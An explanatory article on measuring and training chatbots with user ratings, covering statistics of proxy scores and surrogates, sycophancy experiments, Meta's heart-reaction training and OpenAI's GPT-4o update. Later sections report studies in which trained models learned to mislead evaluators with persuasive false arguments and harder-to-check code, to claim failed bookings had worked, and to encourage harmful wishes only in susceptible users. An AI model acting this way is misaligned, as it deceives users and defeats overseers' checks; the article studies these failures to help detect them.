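The model wrongly approved 24 responses and wrongly rejected 4, so the average correction is (4 − 24) ÷ 400, or −5 percentage points. This lowers the estimate from 85% to 80%. The correction works whether the model's score is too high or too low, because the random sample measures the bias.

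Using the model's verdicts also makes the estimate more precise. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, is roughly

variance of *f* ÷ *N* + variance of (*y* − *f*) ÷ *n*

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.6 percentage points, compared with ±3.8 for the expert checks alone. To reach ±2.6 without the model, experts would have to check about 850 responses instead of 400.

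The gain depends on how closely the model's score matches the experts' judgments. If the model had disagreed with the experts on 60 of the 400 responses instead of 28, the interval would have been no narrower than with the expert checks alone. A less accurate score can widen it. In the 150 customer-service conversations that Bodhwani and colleagues studied, the judge with access to the records was wrong 61 times, and adding its verdicts would have made the interval about 29% wider. Operators can prevent this by multiplying the model's score by a number between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula. A less accurate score gets a smaller number, and 0 leaves only the expert checks.

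User ratings can also serve as the proxy score that is combined with expert checks, with a thumbs-up counted as 1 and everything else as 0. The estimate would be valid but hardly more precise than one based on expert checks alone, because nearly every response would score 0. A program that predicts approval from the text would give more varied scores.

Experts have to draw their sample from all responses, including those that nobody rated. If they check only responses with a thumbs-down, they will learn how often the score is wrong for those responses. The error rate may differ for unrated responses, which are the majority, so the correction may not apply to them.

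## Approval now and benefit later

Even if every user rated every response, most ratings would come too early to show whether the response helped the user. The rating buttons appear as soon as the response does. Someone who asks whether to leave their job can press thumbs-up within seconds, but may need a year to find out whether leaving was wise.

When users rate advice they have not yet acted on, they can only forecast its benefit:

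rating now ≈ expected benefit, given what the user believes now

Some forecasts turn out wrong through luck. These errors matter little to a developer because some people do better than they expected and others do worse, so the average of many ratings is about right. Errors caused by the response do not cancel out. If an assistant makes every plan sound 20% more promising than it is, the ratings will be inflated, and collecting more of them will not reduce the inflation. Showing users more of the assistant's work, as a shop could by displaying the updated order, does not help here because the outcome has not happened yet.

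Cheng and colleagues' experiments on conflicts measured only what people intended to do. Other researchers have searched chat logs for signs of what users did next, or followed people for several weeks.

### Ratings of conversations that could mislead the user

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, examines conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each conversation's potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table shows how often the rating was severe in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

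| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | The user relies on the assistant for moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

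To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers graded a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% overall. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and for those that could distort values or actions. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it does not arise simply because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about software.

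Some of the difference may come from timing. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and potentially distorting conversations became more common over the same period. Suppose 2% of conversations are potentially distorting in the first half of a year, and users approve 77% of all conversations. In the second half, the figures are 6% and 83%. If users like potentially distorting conversations exactly as much as others, they will approve 81.5% of them over the year, compared with 80% of all conversations. Comparing conversations within each month would remove this effect, but the study compares potentially distorting conversations with the average for the whole period.

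Claude's grades also contain errors that matter for the ratings analysis, which depends on the line between mild and moderate. More than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's, but that standard counts a mild case graded as moderate as agreement.

Even an accurate grade would show only potential for harm. In a separate test with invented conversations, a user with a report due at five had not eaten by one o'clock and asked the assistant to decide what to do. One reply told the user to eat at once and then work for 45 minutes, and the researchers' grading program counted it as supporting distortion. The program counted a second reply, which gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user, as avoiding distortion. Someone too tired to think may have good reason to prefer the first reply.

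### When users seemed to have acted

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had really happened, such as a user reporting that they had acted on a false belief. In the December sample, they found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%.

Users who had sent messages written by the assistant to partners or relatives often regretted it. Some said the message did not sound like them or they should have trusted their own intuition. Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them, even when they had ended relationships or lost money as a result. In the rated sample, the share of positive ratings was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their own values or taken on moral judgments that were not theirs, but above average where they had adopted false beliefs. Users see such conversations differently at the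 time than they experience them later, and Anthropic describes this gap as a core part of the problem.

The low ratings for regretted actions partly reflect how the researchers found the cases. They identified distorted actions from what users wrote, using signs that often included regret. They probably would not have counted a user who sent the same kind of message and was pleased with the result. The low ratings therefore do not show that most people who send AI-written messages later regret it.

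Ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative because these users had often acted and still approved. Someone who ends a friendship over an imagined conspiracy may see the friend's anger as further proof of it. Waiting for the consequences does not improve a rating if the false belief also shapes how the user interprets them.

Researchers can see only part of this in single conversations. Someone who regrets a message may never return to say so, or may start a new conversation that the researchers cannot connect to the first. The ratings also come only from people who chose to give them, and people grateful for support may be especially likely to do so. An experiment can avoid both problems by randomly assigning people to an assistant and asking all of them about the results.

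### Choosing the assistant that agrees

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report five experiments on personal advice. They gave the same model, GPT-4o, different instructions. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, and the neutral version presented several perspectives without taking a side. Some experiments also included a challenging version that questioned the user's reasoning.

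In one experiment, 500 people described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of the three versions, without knowing which was which. They then picked the one they most wanted to continue talking to. The sycophantic version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third under an even split.

People who chose this version were more likely than those who chose another to say that the assistant had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Usefulness may still have mattered to them. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that its advice was the most objective.

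Another experiment, with 391 people, produced the same pattern in ratings. Participants rated the sycophantic version much higher than the neutral version for emotional support and for recognizing their strengths, but about equally for practical advice and new perspectives. A single overall score would have combined these judgments, and a developer could easily have concluded that the sycophantic version gave better advice.

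None of the three versions was an ordinary assistant. Because models tend to agree with users by default, the researchers used a second model to remove validating language from the neutral version's replies. The result therefore fits the evidence that people prefer some agreement to none, but it does not show that they would choose the sycophantic version over the product they already use.

### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

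In the longest of these experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three versions or to a group without AI. Those with an assistant had four conversations a week for three weeks, choosing from topics where its agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic version reported feeling better and more understood than people who used the neutral version. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. A developer with only these answers would have concluded that the sycophantic version was better, but the other results give less reason to think so.

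| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions (7-point scale) | 5.51 compared with 5.70 |
| Preference for friends and family over the AI for advice | Smaller by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |
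| Emotional well-being | No significant difference |

The drop in social satisfaction is small and comes from a measure the researchers had listed in advance as exploratory, so it needs confirmation. Over the three weeks, people did not withdraw from others or start to rate themselves significantly higher than the average person. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version did not lead participants to put more blame on the other person in a conflict.

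Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people were less satisfied because the assistant had changed their standard of comparison. People felt more understood by other people than by the assistant, by 0.56 points with the neutral version but only 0.13 with the sycophantic version. In another of the experiments, people also expected talking with a friend, partner or relative to take slightly more effort after one conversation with the sycophantic version.

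This kind of harm would be hard to detect in any rating of the assistant. A user who comes to find their sister less understanding has no reason to blame the assistant, and may even rate it higher because it seems more understanding than she does.

### Liking and wanting come apart

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to have it again. The two usually go together, but people can keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens with AI systems that behave as if they wanted a relationship with the user.

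Researchers adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and sociable. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed personal interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later.

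After each conversation, participants in the main trial rated the assistant from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by about 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. These changes total almost 7 points over the 19 further sessions, and each contributed about half of the narrowing.

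Most studies that compare assistants collect ratings after one or a few conversations. A developer who did so here would have overestimated the lasting advantage of relationship-seeking behaviour almost threefold, even if the only aim was to make the assistant engaging.

Attachment developed differently. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Their ratings averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and also rose faster. Participants who used these versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, although they felt less understood as the weeks passed. They could therefore miss the assistant more while enjoying it less, which is another reason not to treat return visits as proof of benefit.

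Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They may have been reacting to the end of the study, so the trial cannot show whether attachment would have kept growing. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks.

Helpfulness ratings were steadier. Participants found the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions almost equally helpful (a difference of 0.22 points), and this difference did not change significantly over the month. A developer who can ask only one question after the first conversation may therefore get a more lasting answer by asking whether the assistant helped than by asking whether it was likeable.

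But helpfulness ratings also changed for some topics. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional matters or government policy. Helpfulness ratings for emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to policy conversations, and were 4.3 points lower over the whole month. A rating from the first session would therefore have overstated how helpful emotional support was.

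Moderately relationship-seeking versions scored highest for both appeal and attachment, above the most extreme version. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 falls in this moderate range, so current models may already be close to the level that users find most appealing at first.

### Following advice without feeling better

Ratings become more useful if the operator also knows whether users acted on the advice. But people can follow advice that does not help them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied this in a trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies.

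Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed hobbies. Even among participants who considered their problem very severe, 62% said they had followed it.

Personal advice temporarily lowered well-being, possibly because people had spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. At the later check, Luettgau and colleagues found no difference in well-being between people who had received personal advice and people who had talked about hobbies. An operator who measured mood straight after the conversation would have seen a drop that did not last, so early reactions can be too negative as well as too positive.

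The trial also gave some participants a version of GPT-4o that had access to information about them, including their answers to earlier questions. They followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% compared with 73.6%) and later reported higher well-being than participants whose version lacked this information.

The advice may still have been useful, even though the trial showed no overall benefit. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether either conversation was better than none. General well-being is a coarse measure. Someone who follows good advice and persuades their manager to change their working hours may be better off without feeling happier two weeks later. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports of what they had done.

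*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized assistants, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less likely to adopt an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly. An operator could therefore learn something about how convincing advice was from how often users follow it. To learn whether the advice helped, the operator would have to measure the problem itself, for example by asking someone who wanted to sleep better how many hours they now sleep.

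Random assignment matters as much as waiting to measure outcomes. In the month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, participants largely decided how much to use ChatGPT. The heaviest users had worse outcomes, but lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, so this result does not establish how much harm heavy use caused.

### When an early signal can replace a late outcome

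Few developers can wait several months before choosing between two versions of a model. They can use an early signal instead if it meets a strict condition. Let *S* be the early signal, such as a rating, and *Y* the later outcome, such as an exam result. *S* is a valid surrogate for *Y* if

average *Y*, given *S* and the version = average *Y*, given *S*

In other words, among users with the same early signal, the version they used makes no further difference to the later outcome. Medical statisticians call this the Prentice criterion and use it to judge, for example, whether researchers can measure blood pressure in a drug trial instead of waiting for strokes.

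A correlation between the signal and the outcome is not enough. Suppose a company runs a homework assistant that gives students hints. Of the students who approve of the help, 70% pass a later exam, compared with 40% of other students. The company then tests a version that gives full answers, and approval rises from 60% to 80%.

| | Hints | Full answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students who approve | 60% | 80% |
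| Pass rate of students who approve | 70% | 50% |
| Pass rate of other students | 40% | 40% |
| Pass rate predicted from approval | 58% | 64% |
| Actual pass rate | 58% | 48% |

The company uses the old pass rates to predict the pass rate with full answers: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. It expects the pass rate to rise by six percentage points, but the rate falls by ten. Students who approve do better on the exam than those who don't under both versions, but approval is not a valid surrogate for exam results because approving students pass less often when they have had full answers.

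To predict exam results better, the company needs an early signal that reflects what students have learned. Suppose it also gives every student a similar problem to solve without help the next day. Of the students given hints, 60% solve it, compared with 40% of those given full answers. In both groups, the exam pass rate is 78% for students who solve the problem and 28% for those who don't. The predicted pass rates are then 58% with hints and 48% with full answers, which match the real results. The company can drop the version with full answers after one day.

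Often no single signal is good enough, so economists combine several into a surrogate index. They start with past users for whom they know both the early signals and the later outcome:

index = average later outcome of past users with the same early signals

The company calculates the index for each user in a new A/B test and compares the averages for the two versions. For the homework assistant, the index might combine approval, the student's result on the unaided problem and whether the student came back the next week. This method works only if the signals together capture the change's whole effect on the outcome and predict that outcome as well for the new users as they did for the old ones.

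The second requirement can fail even when the product has hardly changed. Suppose cheerful people give higher ratings and also cope better with their problems. High ratings will then predict good outcomes in past data. A version that flatters everyone will also get high ratings from less cheerful people, but it won't make them better at coping. The index will therefore predict an improvement in outcomes that does not occur.

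The three-week experiment on sycophancy shows how hard it is to find a complete surrogate. The gap between feeling understood by the AI and by other people accounted for only 41% of the estimated 0.19-point drop in social satisfaction, leaving about 0.11 points unexplained. Once Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for this gap, the sycophantic version had no significant further effect. That result is consistent with the surrogate condition, but the experiment was not precise enough to rule out a real remaining effect. A developer who used the gap as a surrogate could have missed more than half of the harm.

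Operators can test a proposed index by continuing to follow the users in some A/B tests for several months. They should build the index with some of these tests and check its predictions on others, including tests of the kind of change they want to evaluate. An index that correctly predicts the effect of faster replies may fail for a change in how often the assistant agrees with users, because users can notice a delay at once but may not notice that the assistant has stopped challenging them.

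### Ratings given in hindsight

Another solution is to postpone the rating until the user knows the outcome. Suppose 100 drivers ask for a hotel with free parking. The assistant finds each driver a hotel but can't confirm that it has free parking, and only half of the hotels do. One version of the assistant tells every driver that the hotel has free parking, while the other says it couldn't confirm the parking and suggests phoning first.

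| | Approval after the answer | Approval after the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Claims there is parking | 90% | 50% |
| Suggests phoning first | 60% | 85% |

With these invented figures, the better version loses if the operator asks for ratings straight away and wins if the operator waits. The drivers wanted free parking all along, but only the later rating depends on whether they got it.

In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed a way to use such ratings without the wait. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a model simulates the consequences of a response, and the rater sees them before rating it. In the hotel example, the rater would see that the driver arrived and found no parking before judging the original answer.

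Simulation works best when the consequences follow from facts that the developer can look up. If a database records which hotels have parking, the simulated arrival will be realistic. No such database exists for a conversation about leaving a partner, so a model would have to predict how both people will feel in a year, and it may make the same mistakes in the simulation as in the advice.

Operators can also wait for the real outcome before asking users about it, but many users will not reply. Luettgau and colleagues got about 95% of their participants to come back after two or three weeks, but those people had agreed to take part in a study. The longer operators wait to ask, the more other events, such as bad weather on the trip, affect the answer.

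Users who know the outcome can still misjudge what the response contributed to it, as the developers did in METR's first trial. Someone whose headache has gone, for example, may thank the assistant for advice that made no difference.

An operator can address this by combining the delayed question with an A/B test. A month after the conversations, it could contact a random sample of users of each version and ask about facts, such as whether they found a job or how many nights they slept badly that week. Users do not have to know whether the assistant helped them, because the operator can find that out by comparing the two groups.

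## What happens when models are trained on reactions

When a developer trains a chatbot on user reactions, rather than only recording them, its answers change because the model becomes more likely to write whatever scored well. Ratings can therefore give a fair picture of a model's answers until the developer starts training on them.

### Why a useful measure can be a poor target

Suppose a reaction score is the sum of an answer's quality and an appeal unrelated to quality, such as a cheerful tone:

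score = quality + appeal

Suppose also that both follow a bell curve across the answers a model might give, with standard deviations of 1 for quality and 2 for appeal. The variances of unrelated quantities add, so the score has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or 2.236. Its correlation with quality is 1 ÷ 2.236, or 0.45. That is about twice the correlation Hashemi and colleagues found between satisfaction and factual accuracy, so this would be a fairly good measure by the standards of user reactions.

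The developer has the model write 16 answers, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the model to write more like it. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. Quality accounts for one-fifth of the score's variance, so on average it also accounts for one-fifth of the gain in score.

| | Calculation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
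| Score | 1.766 × 2.236 | 3.95 |
| Quality | 3.95 × 1/5 | 0.79 |
| Appeal | 3.95 × 4/5 | 3.16 |

Quality improves, but by less than half the 1.77 the developer would have gained by picking the best answer. A developer who sees only the score would think the improvement was five times as large as it was.

If the more appealing answers tend to be worse, perhaps because they leave out bad news, quality can fall while the score rises. With a correlation of −0.6 between quality and appeal, the steps are:

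1. The covariance of quality and appeal is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2.
2. The variance of the score is 1 + 4 + 2 × (−1.2) = 2.6, and its standard deviation is 1.612.
3. The chosen answer's score is 1.766 × 1.612 = 2.85 above average.
4. The covariance of quality and the score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2.
5. Quality changes by 2.85 × (−0.2 ÷ 2.6) = −0.22.

Quality falls whenever the correlation is below −(standard deviation of quality ÷ standard deviation of appeal), which is −0.5 here. If the standard deviation of appeal were twice as large, the threshold would be −0.25.

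A developer could detect a conflict between ratings and quality by comparing the two before training, but training can also create one. At first, a model may be able to please users without getting worse, for example by dropping a brusque opening. After that, the remaining ways to raise its score may include agreeing with mistaken users or hiding errors. A correlation measured on answers from before training does not show whether higher ratings will still mean better answers at that point.

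### Hearts at Meta

Meta has trained chatbots to get more heart reactions and tested them on its own users. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because of their link with retention. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-downs with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how many requests users made on the first day, but not for everything that might make someone both more likely to give hearts and more likely to return.

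A difference of 10 percentage points is very large when only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart. People also return out of habit or attachment, so retention does not measure benefit.

The researchers trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a response would get a heart. A reward model is a program that predicts ratings so that developers can train another model on its scores. Its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with changes in how often live users gave hearts, across ten chatbot versions that Meta had not directly trained to win hearts. This showed that the reward model was useful for measuring chatbots, but not yet that it was a good target for training them.

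To test predicted heart reactions as a training target, Han and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3-70B. All three used scores for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3) from reward models based on expert annotators' judgments. Two versions also used predicted hearts, one with a weight of 0.1 and the other with 0.3. In each training step, the model wrote four responses to a request and learned from the one with the highest combined score.

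| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Predicted chance of a heart | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The changes in hearts come from an A/B test with at least a million requests for each version, while the helpfulness and safety figures come from offline tests. A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The plausible range for the increase is 19% to 37% for the version with the larger weight and 1% to 19% for the version with the smaller weight.

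Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the milder version and 16% for the other. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the score's scale has no natural zero. But the helpfulness model was trained on choices between pairs of responses, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as Chatbot Arena, so a difference in scores can be converted into a predicted share of votes. A difference of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the original version's response about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the milder version's smaller difference.

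Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally rose together, yet helpfulness fell as they gave hearts more weight. They explain that choosing a response for its hearts means giving up the chance to choose the most helpful one. Similarly, in the example above, when appeal is unrelated to quality, picking by the reaction score still improves quality, but by 0.79 instead of 1.77. Training on reactions can therefore produce a worse model than training on a better target would, even when reactions don't conflict with quality.

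The clearest fault was needless goodbyes. Users often give a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the larger weight sometimes answered every unclear message with another goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

However, goodbyes can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. If the additional goodbyes were as popular as those in the training data, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%, not the actual 28%. Most of the increase probably came from responses becoming more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, early ratings of emotional conversations overstated how helpful people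 would later find them, so these gains may not last.

The reward model still predicted hearts reasonably well. It predicted increases of 18% and 33% for the two versions, and the actual increases were 9.7% and 28%. The lower helpfulness therefore did not result mainly from prediction errors, since a perfect predictor of hearts would also have rewarded cheerful farewells.

Han and colleagues suspect that the farewells may reduce engagement in the long run, but they report no retention figures for the A/B test. The earlier link between hearts and retention gives little reason to expect better retention. If hearts directly caused people to stay, and the measure used was hearts per message, a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% would increase the odds of retention by only about 0.02%.

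### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was a much less controlled comparison because it changed several things at once. OpenAI scores each response in training with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. According to the company's account of 2 May, the update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

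OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen even if each change looks harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a frank one on the primary signal but 3 points higher on user approval.

| Weight on approval | Net reward for flattery |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 3 = −1.0 |
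| 35% | 0.65 × (−2) + 0.35 × 3 = −0.25 |
| 50% | 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 3 = +0.5 |

If two changes each move 15 percentage points of weight to approval, training can still discourage flattery with either change alone but encourage it with both. A developer who tests the changes only one at a time will miss this.

OpenAI does not separate the effects of the changes in its accounts, so it is not known how much the thumbs signal contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined the update reached a firmer conclusion, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version that OpenAI restored, so the April changes cannot have caused all of the problem.

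User choices between pairs of responses had also shaped GPT-4o. OpenAI asked ChatGPT users for these choices millions of times a day and used them in a method that staff called "local user preference optimization", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. Prerelease versions that OpenAI had trained heavily on such signals showed little improvement on internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning. This resembles Meta's result, where hearts mainly changed the tone.

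The A/B test was a poor check on the update because it measured reactions much like those OpenAI had trained on, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences. Flattery that wins thumbs-ups in training will probably win them in the test too. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag the problem. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

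Two days after completing the release, OpenAI tried to reduce the problem by changing the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation. The next day it began restoring the older version. Users' public reactions had been much more negative than the A/B results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe one exchange in which a user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Users may give a single flattering answer a thumbs-up but become irritated when every answer is flattering. OpenAI has not published data that would test this explanation.

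The company promised several changes. It said it would:

- test for sycophancy before each release,
- treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as grounds to block a release, even if the A/B tests look good,
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions,
- let volunteers try some models before a wider release.

In its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. Measuring long-term satisfaction could catch answers that users later regret. It would be less useful when users adopt a false belief and remain grateful for it, as happened in some of Anthropic's conversations.

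### What OpenAI has done with user signals since

In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It did not give the old or new weights, so outsiders cannot compare them with Meta's. According to the Journal passage quoted by ziyunli, GPT-4o's popularity led engineers to keep using such signals in later updates, although some employees had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

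OpenAI still has commercial reasons to care what users like. Altman told employees in December 2025 to put more work into ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization, according to a Journal report carried by Newsday. Fortune reports that OpenAI also took users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now choose a tone such as "friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is.

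Letting users choose a chatbot's tone provides a warmer one to those who prefer it without making the chatbot warmer for everyone. This is also easier to evaluate than a single reward for being liked, because the developer can check whether the friendly setting makes more mistakes than the others. That check is worthwhile because models trained to be warmer made more mistakes in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments.

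Newer models appear to be less sycophantic. In Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI says sycophancy fell by more than two-thirds from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The article also cites two outside evaluations. Researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

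These results show that a developer can reduce sycophancy in a product that hundreds of millions of people use. They do not show whether OpenAI did so by giving reactions less weight or by adding other training that counteracts them. The difference matters to other developers because, if the pressure towards agreement remains, a later change in how training signals are weighted could bring the problem back.

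### Wrong answers that are harder to spot

Sycophancy is at least visible to a tester who knows to look for it. Training on approval can also produce errors that careful people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed this by having people check the same models' answers before and after training. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

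In one task, the model answered questions about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mainly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

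The researchers trained the reading model using either a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes or one based on people's judgments of answers to similar questions. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The results of the two tests correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as human verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

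| | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Reading, judgments on similar questions | Programming, simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before training | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after training | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| Increase in wrong answers judged correct (percentage points) | 23.5 | 24.1 | 18.3 |

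Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved in any of them. With the judgments on similar questions, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance at choosing between the two answers. They also became more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer.

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in accepted errors can't be explained by the model failing on different questions. With the Chatbot Arena rewards, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. If 40 of 100 answers were wrong both before and after training, evaluators would accept about 19 of them before and 28 after, raising approval by nine percentage points with no increase in correct answers.

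The reading model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Some of its faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. Training had favoured the errors that evaluators did not catch, although Wen and colleagues had not instructed either model to mislead anyone.

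The time limits probably made the effect larger. A 5,000-token passage takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so an evaluator with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument for much of the evidence. Most chatbot users are unlikely to check more thoroughly, but a developer could give paid evaluators more time. The models were also small by 2024 standards, with about seven billion parameters each. Zhu and colleagues later found an effect in the same direction using language-model raters.

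Detecting this kind of error automatically may be difficult. A method that examines internal activations had identified deliberately planted flaws in one model almost perfectly. When Wen and colleagues tried it on the errors that their own training had produced, it did no better than chance.

### Different answers for susceptible users

Average approval can also hide a model that treats a few users badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, initially behaved well in nearly all conversations. The researchers first assumed every user would reward the wrong behaviour.

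| Conversation | What the simulated users tended to reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention of an error | Claim that a failed booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky step | Advice that led to a pleasant experience | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the step |
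| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. The false bookings are an example of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, because the user sees the claim but not the failed attempt.

Williams and colleagues then made the emotional-support setting more realistic by letting only some users reward harmful encouragement. Those users' background information implied they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving the rest appropriate answers.

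A developer who checked average behaviour would probably not notice the harmful answers. Even if every susceptible user received one, only 2% of all answers would be harmful. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain two harmful answers on average, and 13% of samples that size would contain none. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, partly because a test has to contain the right cues to trigger the behaviour.

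The experiment shows what training can produce if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do. The researchers chose the simulated users' tendencies and concede that the one about risky advice is unrealistic. The hints about gullible users may also be more obvious than anything real people reveal. But a chatbot with memory can draw on earlier conversations and stored facts about a user, and OpenAI has said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

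Developers could look for targeting by testing a model with identical requests from users with different backgrounds. They could also compare its answers to people who seem dependent on the chatbot with its answers to everyone else.

### Limits on the weight given to reactions

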